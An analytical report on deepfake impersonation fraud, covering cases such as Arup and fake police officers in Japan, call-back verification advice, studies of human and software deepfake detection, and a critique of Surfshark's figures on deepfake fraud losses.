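In the 2024 Arup case, the fraudsters recorded the whole video meeting in advance and did not interact with the victim during it. The Hong Kong government explained that the false officer gave his instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment orders by instant message. The case therefore doesn't prove that deepfakes could hold a meeting in 2024, but it shows that fraudsters could get a large sum without that ability.

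The Rubio impersonation of mid-June 2025 used less technology and failed. The impostor sent texts and AI-generated voice messages, partly over the encrypted app Signal. *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat* (Ticong, 2025), citing an account of the State Department's cable, reports that the apparent aim was to get sensitive information or access to accounts. One US official called the attempts "not very sophisticated". A voice message lets the impostor avoid a live conversation, but it also gives the target time to think, and a foreign minister can check with an embassy.

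The false police officers in the Osaka area work differently, because they impersonate people the victim has never seen. In June 2026, a woman in her thirties took a call from someone who claimed to be Sato of the Aichi police and told her that a cash card in her name was linked to a crime. The call switched to video, and a man calling himself Inoue held up what looked like a police identity card and questioned her. He forbade her to tell her family, her friends or even a lawyer.

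The call lasted more than an hour. She said later that the man never stumbled over his words and that she felt drawn in. She became suspicious because the callers kept asking for personal information, and she hung up before losing any money. Nobody has shown that Inoue's face was fake. A fake face would add little to the deception, since she didn't know what Inoue should look like, but it would make the man behind it harder to identify.

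| Case | Method | Target | Request | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | Pre-recorded deepfakes in a group video meeting | Finance employee | Confidential transfers | About $25 million |
| Rubio, June 2025 | Texts and AI-generated voice messages | At least five officials | Apparently information or account access | None reported |
| Singapore, May 2026 | Pre-recorded deepfakes in a group Zoom meeting | Apparently a business professional | Emergency funding, with a promise of repayment | At least US$3.8 million |
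| Osaka area, June 2026 | False officers by phone and video; use of AI unproven | Woman in her thirties | Personal information | None |

The two frauds that made money were very similar. Both victims joined a meeting full of apparently important people and mostly listened, and the fake leader never had to answer a question. Each request fit the victim's role, since a finance employee makes transfers and a business contact might be asked for funds. Both victims believed that the matter was confidential. After the meeting, they received instructions by message, which can continue for days without anyone having to appear on video.

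Four cases can't prove that a staged meeting is the most effective method. The Arup and Singapore cases are famous because the losses were enormous, and an identical meeting that didn't fool its target would rarely reach the news. The two failures also had different aims and victims, so the staged meeting may not explain the difference in outcome.

Ordinary police impersonation scams in Japan suggest that preparation matters more than the quality of the deepfake, since many of the fraudsters may have needed only a uniform and a script. There were 10,936 such cases in 2025, with losses of 98.54 billion yen, according to police figures in Machida City's *町田市防犯啓発動画「みんな de まな防犯！」オレオレ詐欺「警察官騙り」編を公開しました* (2026).

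In February 2026 Wakayama Higashi Police Station described a woman in her sixties who believed a caller because he spoke politely. On a video call he showed her an arrest warrant with her name on it, and she sent him her entire savings of 710,000 yen to prove her innocence. She didn't find it odd that a police officer would want money until she had calmed down after the transfer. The police notice doesn't mention AI.

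## Checking a caller who looks and sounds like an official

The woman in Wakayama recognized the fraud once she had calmed down, but by then her savings were gone. A good check gives people time to calm down before they pay, and works even if they can't tell a deepfake from a real face. The best option is a call-back check, in which the target ends the contact and then reaches the supposed caller through a number or address they found independently.

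### What to do, and in what order

Japanese police and the FBI recommend most of the steps below. Checking the picture and sound comes last because they are the least reliable evidence.

1. Promise nothing, including things that seem free, such as keeping the call secret. In its December 2025 alert, the FBI described impersonators who ask for an authentication code, which lets them sync their own device with the victim's contact list, or for an introduction to someone the victim knows. Neither request costs the victim money, but both give the impersonators new people to approach. Someone who has already agreed to help will also find it harder to hang up.

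2. Ask for the caller's details, then end the call. Fukui Prefecture tells residents to ask anyone who claims to be a police officer for a name, unit, phone number and extension. The real office can check these, and hanging up ends the pressure. Don't let the caller transfer the call instead. Yamanashi Prefecture describes a fraud in which a false officer from one police force passes the victim to a false officer from another, so that each seems to vouch for the other.

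3. Find the office's number independently. The number on the screen is no help, because fraudsters can make a real police station's number appear there, and Kyoto Prefecture warned in April 2026 that nobody can tell the difference by looking. Search results can mislead too. In a July 2026 alert about people impersonating its own staff, the FBI advised readers to type its complaint site's address into the browser and avoid "sponsored" results, which usually come from paid imitators. For a Japanese ministry, the address should end in go.jp, which only government bodies can use.

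4. Call back and ask about this particular contact. Japan's police give companies the same advice about calls from banks in the National Police Agency's *Cyber Police Agency Letter 2025 Vol.12* (2025), which recommends calling the branch or the bank's main number. It isn't enough for the ministry to confirm that the secretary exists, since fraudsters borrow real names. The useful question is whether that secretary arranged a call with this person at this time. If nobody at the office knows, the answer for now is no.

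5. Ask a second person. A colleague or relative hasn't spent an hour listening to the caller and may notice at once that the story makes no sense. Fraudsters know this. Yamaguchi Prefecture lists "don't tell even your family" among phrases that always indicate a scam. People in Japan who have nobody to ask can call the consumer hotline on 188 or the police advice line on #9110.

6. Only then consider the picture and sound. An obvious fault is a good reason to stop, but a flawless picture is no reason to go ahead.

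The FBI's December alert supports this order. Its first recommendation is to research the sender, find a phone number independently and call it.

Later in the alert, the FBI suggests looking for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows, delays and unnatural movements, and listening closely to tone and word choice. But it also warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one and that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. By July 2026 the FBI was also warning that scammers generate video for live chats, partly to "prove" that the victim is dealing with a real person, so a caller's offer to switch on the camera doesn't show that they are genuine.

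People can reject false police officers without these checks. Kyoto Prefecture says officers do not show identity cards or arrest warrants on video calls, and Fukui Prefecture says they never make contact by social media or video call. Anyone who appears on LINE as an officer with a warrant is therefore a fraud, even if the video is not a deepfake. No such rule covers ministers, who do hold video calls, so someone who gets a call from Koizumi has to check whether it is really him.

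### Hijacked accounts and deference

A call-back check fails if the target calls back through a channel the fraudster controls. If a fraudster took over the WeChat account of Koizumi's real secretary, the name, photo and old messages would all be genuine, and a target who hung up and called the same account would reach the fraudster.

In May 2025 the FBI described impersonators of US officials who tried to build rapport before gaining access to personal accounts. Each stolen account would make the next approach more believable. In December the FBI advised anyone who gets a message from a familiar person at a new number to check through a platform the two have already used. That is sensible when only the new number is suspicious, but it doesn't help when the thief has stolen the old account. The target then needs to use a different channel, such as phoning the ministry's switchboard or speaking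 to the secretary in person, even if that may mean waiting until the office opens.

Other people never make the call because they don't want to seem to doubt a minister. Biometric Update's *Japanese researchers, telecoms work to combat deepfakes in hierarchical culture* quotes another trade publication's view that Japanese employees hesitate to question their superiors. Neither publication provides a measurement of this hesitation, and the frauds in Hong Kong and Singapore suggest that deference is not unique to Japan. It is still a real problem, and telling people to be braver is poor advice.

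Employees can check a caller more easily when a rule requires them to call back about every request of a certain kind. Following the rule doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and the minister's office has little reason to take offense at a procedure that applies to everybody. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends call-backs, confirmation through a second channel and approval by two people for high-value actions. With two approvers, a fraudster who has convinced one employee still has to get past another, who may never have seen the video.

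The caller's reaction to the rule is also informative. In an example Ho and colleagues invented, a fake chief executive responds to a request to check with the finance chief by insisting there is no time. Genuine calls can be urgent too, and the researchers leave open whether signs like this reliably distinguish them from frauds. Even so, a real secretary has little reason to object to someone calling the secretary's office to check.

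### Codewords, private questions and gestures

The FBI suggests agreeing on a secret word or phrase with family members. The ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet the charitable arm of the American Bankers Association produced with the FBI, recommends the same for loved ones. A codeword costs almost nothing, but people have to agree on it in advance and remember to ask for it when they are frightened. It fails if a thief can read a chat where someone wrote it down. It is also useless to a person who has never dealt with Koizumi before. The minister's closest staff could use one, though a word that dozens of officials know won't stay secret for long.

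The target can ask a question that only the real person could answer, which needs no preparation. Ho and colleagues cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which the recipient stopped by asking about something the two men both knew. This is harder with a politician like Koizumi, whose travels, meetings and family history are public, because an impostor could look up many of the answers during the call. The target needs to ask about a private memory that doesn't appear in any messages the impostor may have stolen. A wrong answer is a good reason to hang up, although real people forget things too. A right answer is weaker evidence, as is knowledge of the target's personal details, and Fukui Prefecture warns residents not to trust callers merely because they know such details.

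Asking the caller to turn, lean or cover part of the face would expose a recording, which can't follow instructions. Live face replacement is harder to detect. In the trial by Firc and colleagues, software judged each session while the volunteers followed random instructions. The researchers measured how well it ranked fakes above genuine recordings with a score called AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The software scored 0.878 when people sat still and 0.988 when it averaged its readings over all the movements.

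Turning or leaning the head seemed to help more than smiling or raising the eyebrows, but with only six volunteers, the differences between individual gestures could be due to chance. The complete system, which also rejected people who failed to finish a movement in time, let through 2 of the 72 fake sessions and wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones. Those are good results for software, but the experiment didn't test whether a person on a call could judge the same movements by eye.

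If a target asks the caller to make one movement, leaning towards the camera is a reasonable choice, since some animated portraits keep the head in one place. Asking a minister to do this is awkward, and an impostor can refuse by blaming the connection. Even a caller who leans in may be an accomplice using convincing face-swapping software.

Meeting in person avoids all these problems but takes the most time. Ho and colleagues describe a suspected deepfake applicant for a remote job in Tokyo in 2026 who withdrew when the employer required in-person attendance. Later checks linked the identity in the application to a real executive. The employer avoided hiring the applicant without having to prove that the video was fake.

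### How well people judge faces and voices

People who can't check a call straight away tend to judge it by how the caller looks and sounds. This is better than guessing, but not reliable enough to protect a large payment. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite a review of 56 studies in which 86,155 participants were right 55.5 percent of the time across all kinds of media. They did best with audio, at 62 percent.

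In Müller and Choong's own study, 1,768 people played an online game, making 35,532 judgments about English voice clips, half of them real. Players recognized 71.2 percent of the fakes, almost the same share as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1 percent of the genuine clips, down from 72.7 percent. The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings without getting better at finding the fakes. However, the newer game took genuine clips from collections that didn't exist in 2021, which could explain some of the drop.

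Accuracy also varied by voice generator. Players detected only 61.3 percent of clips from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to use. Practice raised accuracy from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after more than fifteen, where it levelled off. The game told players after each round whether they were right, which fraud victims don't usually learn during a call.

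Someone who answers a call usually considers whether the voice belongs to the right person, not whether it is artificial. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both judgments on 604 listeners, using clones of 220 speakers. One group, given no warning about AI, heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so they weren't simply answering yes every time. The other group knew that some clips were artificial and still identified only 60.8 percent of the clones.

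Listeners in *VIPBench* (2026) were harder to fool. When they compared a real speaker with a clone of that speaker, they answered "different" 41 percent of the time and accepted the clone the other 59 percent. The two studies used different recordings and cloning software, which may explain the gap. Both rates are too high for anyone to treat a familiar voice as proof of identity.

Koizumi's close colleagues might be better than the public at telling whether a caller is really him. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested only unfamiliar voices, but it cites earlier research in which people recognized the voices of partners and friends much more reliably than voices they knew slightly. Most people in Japan know Koizumi's voice from television, so they probably know it only slightly.

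Video gives people more cues to judge by, some of them misleading. The 195 young adults in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* identified genuine clips slightly more accurately than deepfakes. Those who paid attention to the face caught 84 percent of the deepfakes. Those who relied on production quality did worse than chance on both real and fake clips. This matters for video calls, where a poor picture is normal.

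Arisoy and colleagues asked 24 viewers to decide whether each speaker was the person named, which is close to the question a target faces. The viewers took longer over the answers they got wrong than over the ones they got right, so taking more time didn't prevent their mistakes.

| Test | Material | Fakes recognized | Genuine recordings recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | English voice clips | 71.2% | 64.1% |
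| Barrington and colleagues | English voice clips | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Short videos of public figures | 72% | 79% |

The participants in these three tests knew that some of the recordings were fake, and nobody was pressing them for money. Someone who believes a minister is on the line would probably do worse.

### How detectors perform outside the laboratory

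Software is often better than people at spotting fakes among recordings from research collections. Müller and Choong's detector correctly classified 94.5 percent of the clips in their game. Such results are a poor guide to how well software would detect a fraudster's call, because the fraudster may use a generator whose output the detector was not trained on.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people came across in 2024 and flagged as possibly fake. They were social media users and users of a checking service, many of them journalists. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The AUC of freely available detectors, a measure of how well they distinguish real from fake, was on average 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on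 older research collections.

JStories reported this as a loss of roughly 45 to 50 percent of the detectors' accuracy, which understates the problem. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that falls by half from a nearly perfect score performs little better than guessing. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The best of the three video detectors fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

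Commercial detectors did better. The best of the 22 that the researchers tried reached 78 percent accuracy on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. The test may be harder than everyday use, since people tended to submit clips they couldn't judge themselves. But the audio result may be too high, because when the researchers couldn't trace a clip's origin, they used commercial detectors to help decide whether it was fake, and then tested commercial detectors against those labels.

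Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted a simple image detector's training settings and raised its accuracy on the same collection by 18 points to 81 percent, close to the best commercial system. But developers have to repeat this work as generators change. In *SynthForensics*, three detectors designed specifically for fully synthetic video still performed close to chance, even before compression damaged the picture.

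A live call is even harder to check, because most detectors examine a finished recording. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* describes an exception, which tracks where each person in a two-way call is looking. It reached 82.5 percent accuracy on two kinds of live deepfake, using recordings from the researchers' own video app. The researchers warn that it could wrongly flag people with a squint or unusual habits of eye contact, because their data didn't properly represent them.

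Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says most existing tools come from abroad, and that the voice detectors are unsuitable for Japanese speech because their developers trained and tested them on English or Chinese. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, even audio detectors with extra training on part of the collection were about 7 percent less accurate on languages other than English. The telecoms company NTT East and NABLAS, an AI startup, have developed an app that checks phone calls for artificial voices, according to Biometric Update, which gives no accuracy figure.

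### What is known about Japan's own detector

The best-known Japanese detector is SYNTHETIQ VISION, a tool from the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo that looks for fake faces in images and video. The internet company CyberAgent has used it since 2023 to protect digital doubles of celebrities, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funded part of the research (*First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan*, 2025). In June 2026 the institute extended the tool to fake images of disasters, JStories reported. The institute is also contributing to a platform for countering disinformation that a group led by Fujitsu is trying out with fact-checkers and government offices.

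On a 2025 poster, the National Institute of Informatics put the detector's accuracy at more than 90 percent on "our evaluation data". The poster doesn't describe that data or give separate rates for missed fakes and false alarms. JST says the tool can judge compressed or low-resolution video "with a certain degree of reliability", but gives no figure. The tool isn't suited to a call in progress, because the target would have to record the call, upload the file and wait in a queue for the result.

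SYNTHETIQ VISION is derived from MesoNet, a detector from 2018. On *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a public collection of newer deepfakes, MesoNet averaged 47.9, which is about what guessing would achieve if the score is AUC, the usual measure in this field. A variant of MesoNet averaged 63.8. These results aren't a fair measure of the current tool, but they show how poorly a detector can perform on newer deepfakes without retraining. The 90 percent figure needs a similar test, ideally on compressed recordings of Japanese video calls.

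### Why an alarm may be false

Even a detector that kept its accuracy in everyday use could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 call in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but also flags 5 percent of the real calls. These numbers are invented and don't describe any actual product. Out of 10,000 calls, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real calls.

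| | Fake calls | Real calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All calls | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged calls are fake, or about 15 percent. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are so many more real calls to be wrong about. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula:

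share of flagged calls that are fake = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all calls that are fake, c is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of real calls that it wrongly flags. In the example, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 percent. Cutting false flags from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to about 48 percent. But if only 1 call in 1,000 were fake, only about 8.3 percent of this better detector's alarms would be correct, as Ho and colleagues calculate, with roughly eleven false alarms for every fake it caught.

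The example suits a company that screens every call it receives. An unexpected video call from the defense minister is much more likely to be fake than an ordinary call, so missed fakes become a bigger concern than false alarms. If half of such calls were fake, the same detector would flag 90 fakes and 5 real calls out of 200, so nearly 95 percent of the flagged calls would be fake. But it would also pass 10 fakes and 95 real calls. Almost 1 in 10 of the passed calls would therefore be fake, which is too great a risk for anyone sending a large sum.

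A call-back check avoids this arithmetic because it doesn't use the video. Even a better deepfake can't change who answers the phone at the Ministry of Defense. To defeat the check, the fraudster would have to tamper with the number the target calls, compromise someone inside the office or talk the target out of calling. The check also works against fraud that involves no AI, such as an actor in a police uniform or genuine footage shown under a false pretext. If the original call was real, the target loses a few minutes and may be embarrassed. The man in Singapore discovered the fraud this way, but only after he had paid.

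## Checking the claim that deepfake fraud losses tripled

Surfshark told Japanese voters that losses to deepfake fraud had risen from $360 million in 2024 to $1.1 billion in 2025. Both figures are totals of the losses reported by police or in news articles, not estimates of everything fraudsters took.

Nearly half of the $1.1 billion seems to come from a single Malaysian figure, which covers the wrong year and includes frauds that did not involve deepfakes. Without it, reported losses rose by about two-thirds instead of tripling.

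### How Surfshark built the total

Surfshark combined two incident databases, the AI Incident Database and one belonging to Resemble AI. Resemble AI sells voice generation and deepfake detection, so, like Surfshark, it benefits when people worry about deepfakes.

Surfshark's researchers included an incident if it involved fake video, images or audio and the media had covered it. If the incident was a fraud and the article clearly stated a financial loss, they counted the loss. They also sorted these frauds into 14 types and noted which had started on social media.

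A fraud loss is counted only if the victim realizes what happened and tells someone, and a journalist writes an article that mentions both a deepfake and a sum of money. Most frauds don't meet these conditions. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) lists 289 consumer frauds and 41 corporate frauds for the year. No damage was reported for 83 percent of the consumer frauds and 71 percent of the corporate ones, so all the reported losses come from only about 60 incidents. Of all the deepfake incidents in the report, 81 percent had just one news outlet as a source, so there is often no second account to check a sum against.

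The Koizumi calls, a typical impersonation, would count as a deepfake incident under this method but add nothing to the total losses, because nobody has reported any losses from them.

### Nine months compared with twelve

The losses in Surfshark's comparison for "2025" appear to cover only January to September, because the study's data stop there. The text omits this.

Surfshark's later figures support this reading. In November 2026 Surfshark put losses for all of 2025 at $2.52 billion, including $1.26 billion in the last quarter. That leaves $1.26 billion for the first nine months, which is fairly close to the $1.1 billion it published in January.

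Surfshark compared nine months of losses with a full year without labelling the cut-off, which made growth look smaller. Losses of $360 million over a full year come to $30 million a month, while $1.1 billion over nine months is about $122 million a month, roughly four times as much. The Malaysian figure had a bigger effect and made growth look larger.

### A Malaysian figure that may be nearly half the total

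The January study's breakdown by platform contains the evidence for this. When an article named several social media platforms, Surfshark divided the loss equally among them. Telegram's share of the 2025 losses was $167 million.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1136* describes investment scams in which fraudsters reportedly used deepfakes of Malaysia's prime minister and other public figures. It puts the alleged loss at 2.11 billion ringgit, or about $500 million, and names Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. Dividing $500 million equally among the three platforms gives about $167 million each, which matches Telegram's total. Digital Journal's *The global reach of deepfakes revealed*, which covers a later Surfshark count, puts Malaysia's losses at $502 million, 99.7 percent of them from investment schemes.

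The timing also supports the link. Surfshark's *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million*, released in mid-2025, put losses for the first half of that year at $410 million. The Malaysian entry is dated 4 July. By October, Surfshark's total for 2025 had reached about $1 billion, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. Surfshark's January article doesn't list the incidents behind its total, so the link is still an inference, but it is very unlikely that a different set of frauds would produce the same numbers.

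The 2.11 billion ringgit figure came from a press conference by Michael Chong, who runs the complaints department of the Malaysian Chinese Association, a political party. The Star's *Going deep to study scammers using AI deepfake videos* (2025) reports that he shared police data on 13,956 scam cases in 2024, but doesn't describe them as deepfake cases. The New Straits Times, whose article appears in the AI Incident Database as *AI deepfakes of PM, tycoons used in scams* (2025), opened with AI-generated videos and then reported that the money "was lost to these scams last year," which turned a total for scams into a total for deepfake scams.

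The two newspapers also disagree about what Chong's 85 percent figure measures. The Star reports it as the share of scams that began on platforms such as Facebook, while the New Straits Times reports it as the share of victims who invested after watching a fake promotional video. Unless Chong used the same percentage for both, at least one newspaper misunderstood him.

Other evidence makes it very unlikely that deepfakes caused the whole loss. Chong himself said the videos had become rampant over the previous four to five months, or since early 2025, after the year the police data covered. According to RinggitPlus' *Investment Fraud Drained RM1.47 Billion From Malaysians In 2025* (2026), Malaysian police recorded 848.6 million ringgit in losses from investment fraud of every kind in 2024. The 2.11 billion ringgit must therefore include other types of crime.

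OECD's *Deepfake Scams Lead to Significant Financial Losses in Malaysia* (2024) gives a much smaller figure for deepfakes. In August 2024, police were investigating more than 450 scams that used imitated voices and had cost victims 2.72 million ringgit. That figure excludes fake investment videos and the rest of the year, and it comes from a summary written by software, so the true figure for deepfakes could be much higher. But it would have to be more than 700 times as high to reach 2.11 billion.

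The AI Incident Database entry describes the videos as "purported" and the money as "allegedly lost," but those qualifications disappear once someone adds the number to a total.

The choice of what to do with this figure determines whether losses tripled, rose moderately or fell.

| Treatment of the Malaysian figure | 2024 | January–September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in 2025, as Surfshark appears to have done | $360 million | $1.1 billion | About three times as much |
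| Left out | $360 million | About $600 million | Up by about two-thirds |
| Moved to 2024 | About $860 million | About $600 million | Down by about 30 percent |

Leaving this sum out is the best choice, because nobody knows how much of it went to deepfake scams. Moving it to 2024 would correct the year but still count all of it as deepfake losses. Without it, losses per month in 2025 were still a little more than twice the 2024 level, so the study gives some evidence of growth.

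### Other losses that may not belong in the count

The mid-2025 release described several of the larger cases, and some are doubtful. One concerns more than 1,100 attempts to get loans in Indonesia with AI-generated images that could pass an identity check. Surfshark included $138.5 million for this, but called the sum "potential losses." An attempted loan may have cost the lender nothing. The release doesn't date the sum. If Surfshark assigned it to 2024, removing it would lower that year's total to about $220 million and make the later growth look steeper.

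In another case, a call center in Tbilisi, Georgia, took $35 million from more than 6,000 people. The fraudsters used deepfake celebrity endorsements, along with trained sales agents and fake trading screens that showed high profits. Surfshark counted the whole loss as deepfake fraud, which is defensible if its total means money lost in schemes that used a deepfake at any point. But most people who hear the total in a warning would probably be misled into thinking that victims would have kept all that money if deepfakes didn't exist.

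Surfshark's total includes some AI frauds that don't imitate a real person. In one, someone earned $10 million in royalties from AI-generated music. In others, fraudsters send pet owners fake photos of their lost animals. The sums are small enough to make little difference to the total.

The losses in cases Surfshark misses could easily exceed those in the cases it shouldn't have counted. But Surfshark can't estimate the missing losses from news coverage, and they don't make the Malaysian figure any more accurate. The missing cases also make growth harder to measure. If journalists became more interested in deepfakes in 2025, reported losses would rise even if fraudsters stole the same amount as before.

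### How the figures changed

Surfshark has revised its numbers repeatedly as databases added incidents. The table shows what it had published for each year at different times.

| Release | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $359 million | $410 million (first half) |
| October 2025 | Nearly $400 million | About $1 billion (so far) |
| January 2026 | $360 million | $1.1 billion (apparently to September) |
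| Spring 2026 | Not in the published summaries | $1.65 billion |
| November 2026 | $335 million | $2.52 billion |

The spring figure comes from *Deepfake Fraud Causes Billions in Losses* (2026), a summary by KnowBe4, which sells security training. Surfshark added a third source, the OECD's incident monitor, for the November study.

More incidents don't necessarily mean more losses. In its mid-2025 release, Surfshark counted 150 deepfake incidents of all kinds for 2024. In November 2026 it counted 399 for the same year, but its estimate of 2024 losses was about 7 percent lower. Most incidents add little or nothing to the total, which depends mainly on a few very large ones.

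The OECD monitor also carries a risk, because some of its entries cover national statistics. OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), dated 12 July, treats $893 million of losses in the United States and £1.28 billion of fraud in the United Kingdom as parts of a single incident. Surfshark evidently didn't add those sums to its total, since it reports only $206 million worldwide for the third quarter of 2026. It must therefore have filtered out at least some such totals, which makes its apparent inclusion of the Malaysian total more surprising.

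The count for late 2025 probably includes another very large sum. Resemble AI's annual report lists the year's largest consumer fraud at $700 million, more than half of its consumer total. This is probably a European cryptocurrency fraud network that police broke up in October and November. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria participates in international bust of cryptocurrency fraud network* (2025) quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, on deceptive advertisements that impersonate celebrities and politicians, "often using deepfake videos." *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled* (Riehle, 2026) reports that the network processed more than €700 million in illicit funds, but no one has traced all of that money to victims who saw a deepfake.

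At the exchange rate of the time, €700 million was worth about $800 million. If Surfshark counted this case, it would make up nearly two-thirds of the record $1.26 billion for the last quarter of 2025. The estimate for 2025 as a whole rose by $870 million between spring and November, which is enough to include it. But Indonesia's losses could also explain part of that increase. They rose from $139 million to $615 million over the same months, and Surfshark's November article doesn't explain why.

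Revisions have also lowered some figures. In spring, Hong Kong ranked third in the world with $229 million. By November it had dropped out of the top six, and sixth-placed Canada had $141 million, so Surfshark must have removed or reassigned at least $88 million. Changes this large make any figure for a single country or year provisional.

### Whether losses are still rising

Surfshark's November study reports that losses rose by 55 percent, from $1.44 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $2.24 billion in the next twelve. More than half of the later sum comes from the last quarter of 2025.

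The same data show a fall if the comparison uses only the first nine months of each year.

| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $1.26 billion | $972 million | Down 23 percent |
| Deepfake incidents of all kinds | 651 | 809 | Up 24 percent |

Losses also fell within 2026, from $452 million in the first quarter to $315 million in the second and $206 million in the third. Incidents kept rising, but more slowly, and by the third quarter they were only 3 percent above the year before. Incidents can rise while losses fall because about two-thirds of the incidents in Surfshark's data since 2020 aren't frauds. An increase in political or sexual deepfakes, for example, would raise the incident count without changing the losses.

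Neither the 55 percent rise nor the 23 percent fall is reliable. If the first nine months of 2025 still include about $500 million from Malaysia, removing it turns the fall into a rise of about 28 percent. Removing both the Malaysian figure and the cryptocurrency network from the twelve-month comparison leaves a rise of about 52 percent, almost the same as Surfshark's headline. The match is partly luck, because the two sums are on opposite sides of the comparison, but it means the headline could be roughly right.

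The totals for the most recent quarters are also likely to rise, because police may take months to announce a case, and journalists and database editors then need time to report and record it. In spring, Surfshark's figure for 2025 was $1.65 billion. The last quarter could have accounted for only about $550 million of that, assuming the figures for earlier months hadn't changed much since January. By November, the total for that quarter had more than doubled. If the total for the third quarter of 2026 rose by the same proportion, it would pass $400 million, and the decline during the year would mostly disappear.

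### Where the money went

Fake investment offers account for most of the losses in the January study. Fraudsters used deepfakes of celebrities, business leaders or financial experts to recommend investments, and victims lost $886 million, or 80 percent of the total. Without the Malaysian figure, the share would be about 64 percent, still by far the largest of any type. The fake Kihara video fits this pattern much better than the Koizumi calls because it was a public appeal to invest.

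Frauds like a fake minister asking for money made up a tiny share of the losses Surfshark reported. In mid-2025 it mentioned a deepfake of Italy's defense minister asking for funds to free kidnapped journalists. It placed the case in a group of four fraud types that together accounted for $2.5 million of the $897 million in losses. In November, impersonation of government agencies was again among the remaining categories, which together made up less than 1 percent of losses.

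Surfshark's count by method includes 25 frauds since 2020 that began with a video call, with total losses of $363 million. They make up 3 percent of the 768 fraud incidents and 9 percent of the losses. The average loss was $14.5 million, but this is a poor guide to the typical case, because a few very large corporate frauds can produce such an average and smaller frauds are covered less often in articles. Surfshark describes these calls as real-time deepfakes, but its method note also includes pre-recorded video, which the fraudsters used in the Arup case.

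Surfshark classifies each fraud by its first-contact channel, where the victim first encountered the scam. That channel can be hard to identify for a staged call. If the false secretary first wrote to the targets on WeChat, the Koizumi calls would belong under messaging apps, even though the deepfake appeared on video.

Changes in these categories can look like changes in crime. In January, Surfshark counted WhatsApp and Telegram as social media and attributed $366 million in losses to them for 2025 alone. In November, it counted messaging apps separately and attributed $84 million to all of them combined for the whole period since 2020. The November study assigned each fraud to one main channel, so a scam that started with a Facebook advertisement and continued on WhatsApp would no longer count towards WhatsApp. Surfshark notes that fraudsters often use messaging apps to continue scams that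 began elsewhere.

The figures for video calls changed just as abruptly. In summer 2026, IT-Online reported $62 million for video platforms out of total losses of $3.7 billion. By November the total had risen by about $210 million, but the amount for video calls had risen by $301 million. New cases can't explain all of that increase, so Surfshark must have reclassified some old ones. They probably came from a broad "impersonation fraud" category that held $911 million in summer and no longer existed in November.

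Fraud by people posing as relatives nearly disappeared from Surfshark's figures. In spring, Surfshark reported that it had cost victims in the United States $124 million and called the trend "particularly concerning." In November, Surfshark included this type among the remaining categories, which together totaled $14.6 million worldwide. At least $109 million had moved to other categories or dropped out of the count within about six months, which makes the spring figure hard to defend.

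Celebrity investment offers made up 80 percent of losses in January's study, which covers 2025 alone, and 45 percent in November's, which covers everything since 2020, so the two percentages shouldn't be compared directly. November's second-largest category was finance and banking fraud, with $1.14 billion in losses. It includes bank impersonation, phishing, voice-cloned payment requests and faked identity checks. Investment scams were the most expensive type in both studies.

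### What the official figures count

Japanese police publish a figure for SNS-type investment fraud, which overlaps with much of Surfshark's largest category. SNS stands for "social networking service," the usual Japanese term for social media. Tottori Prefecture defines this fraud as building trust through repeated messages, without meeting the victim, and then taking money as an investment or as a fee for withdrawing profits. Romance fraud is a separate category.

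Police recorded 9,538 cases in 2025, up 48.7 percent, with losses of 127.47 billion yen, up 46.3 percent, according to preliminary figures in BrokersView's *Japan's 2025 Fraud Crisis Exposes Risks of Social Media Hype* (2026). At about 150 yen to the dollar, the losses were roughly $850 million, or about 40 percent of Japan's total fraud losses that year.

It is unknown how much of Japan's social media investment fraud involved AI. The definition doesn't mention AI, and fraudsters don't need it. Kanagawa's prefectural police describe false advertisements that misuse the names and photos of famous people, which can be made with ordinary photos. Japan's figure therefore can't confirm or refute a claim about deepfakes. But it shows that social media investment fraud in Japan was large and growing quickly, which would have been a better basis for a warning to Japanese readers than a worldwide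 total. In Surfshark's data, Japan's losses since 2020 are no more than $141 million, because Japan isn't among the six countries with the highest losses.

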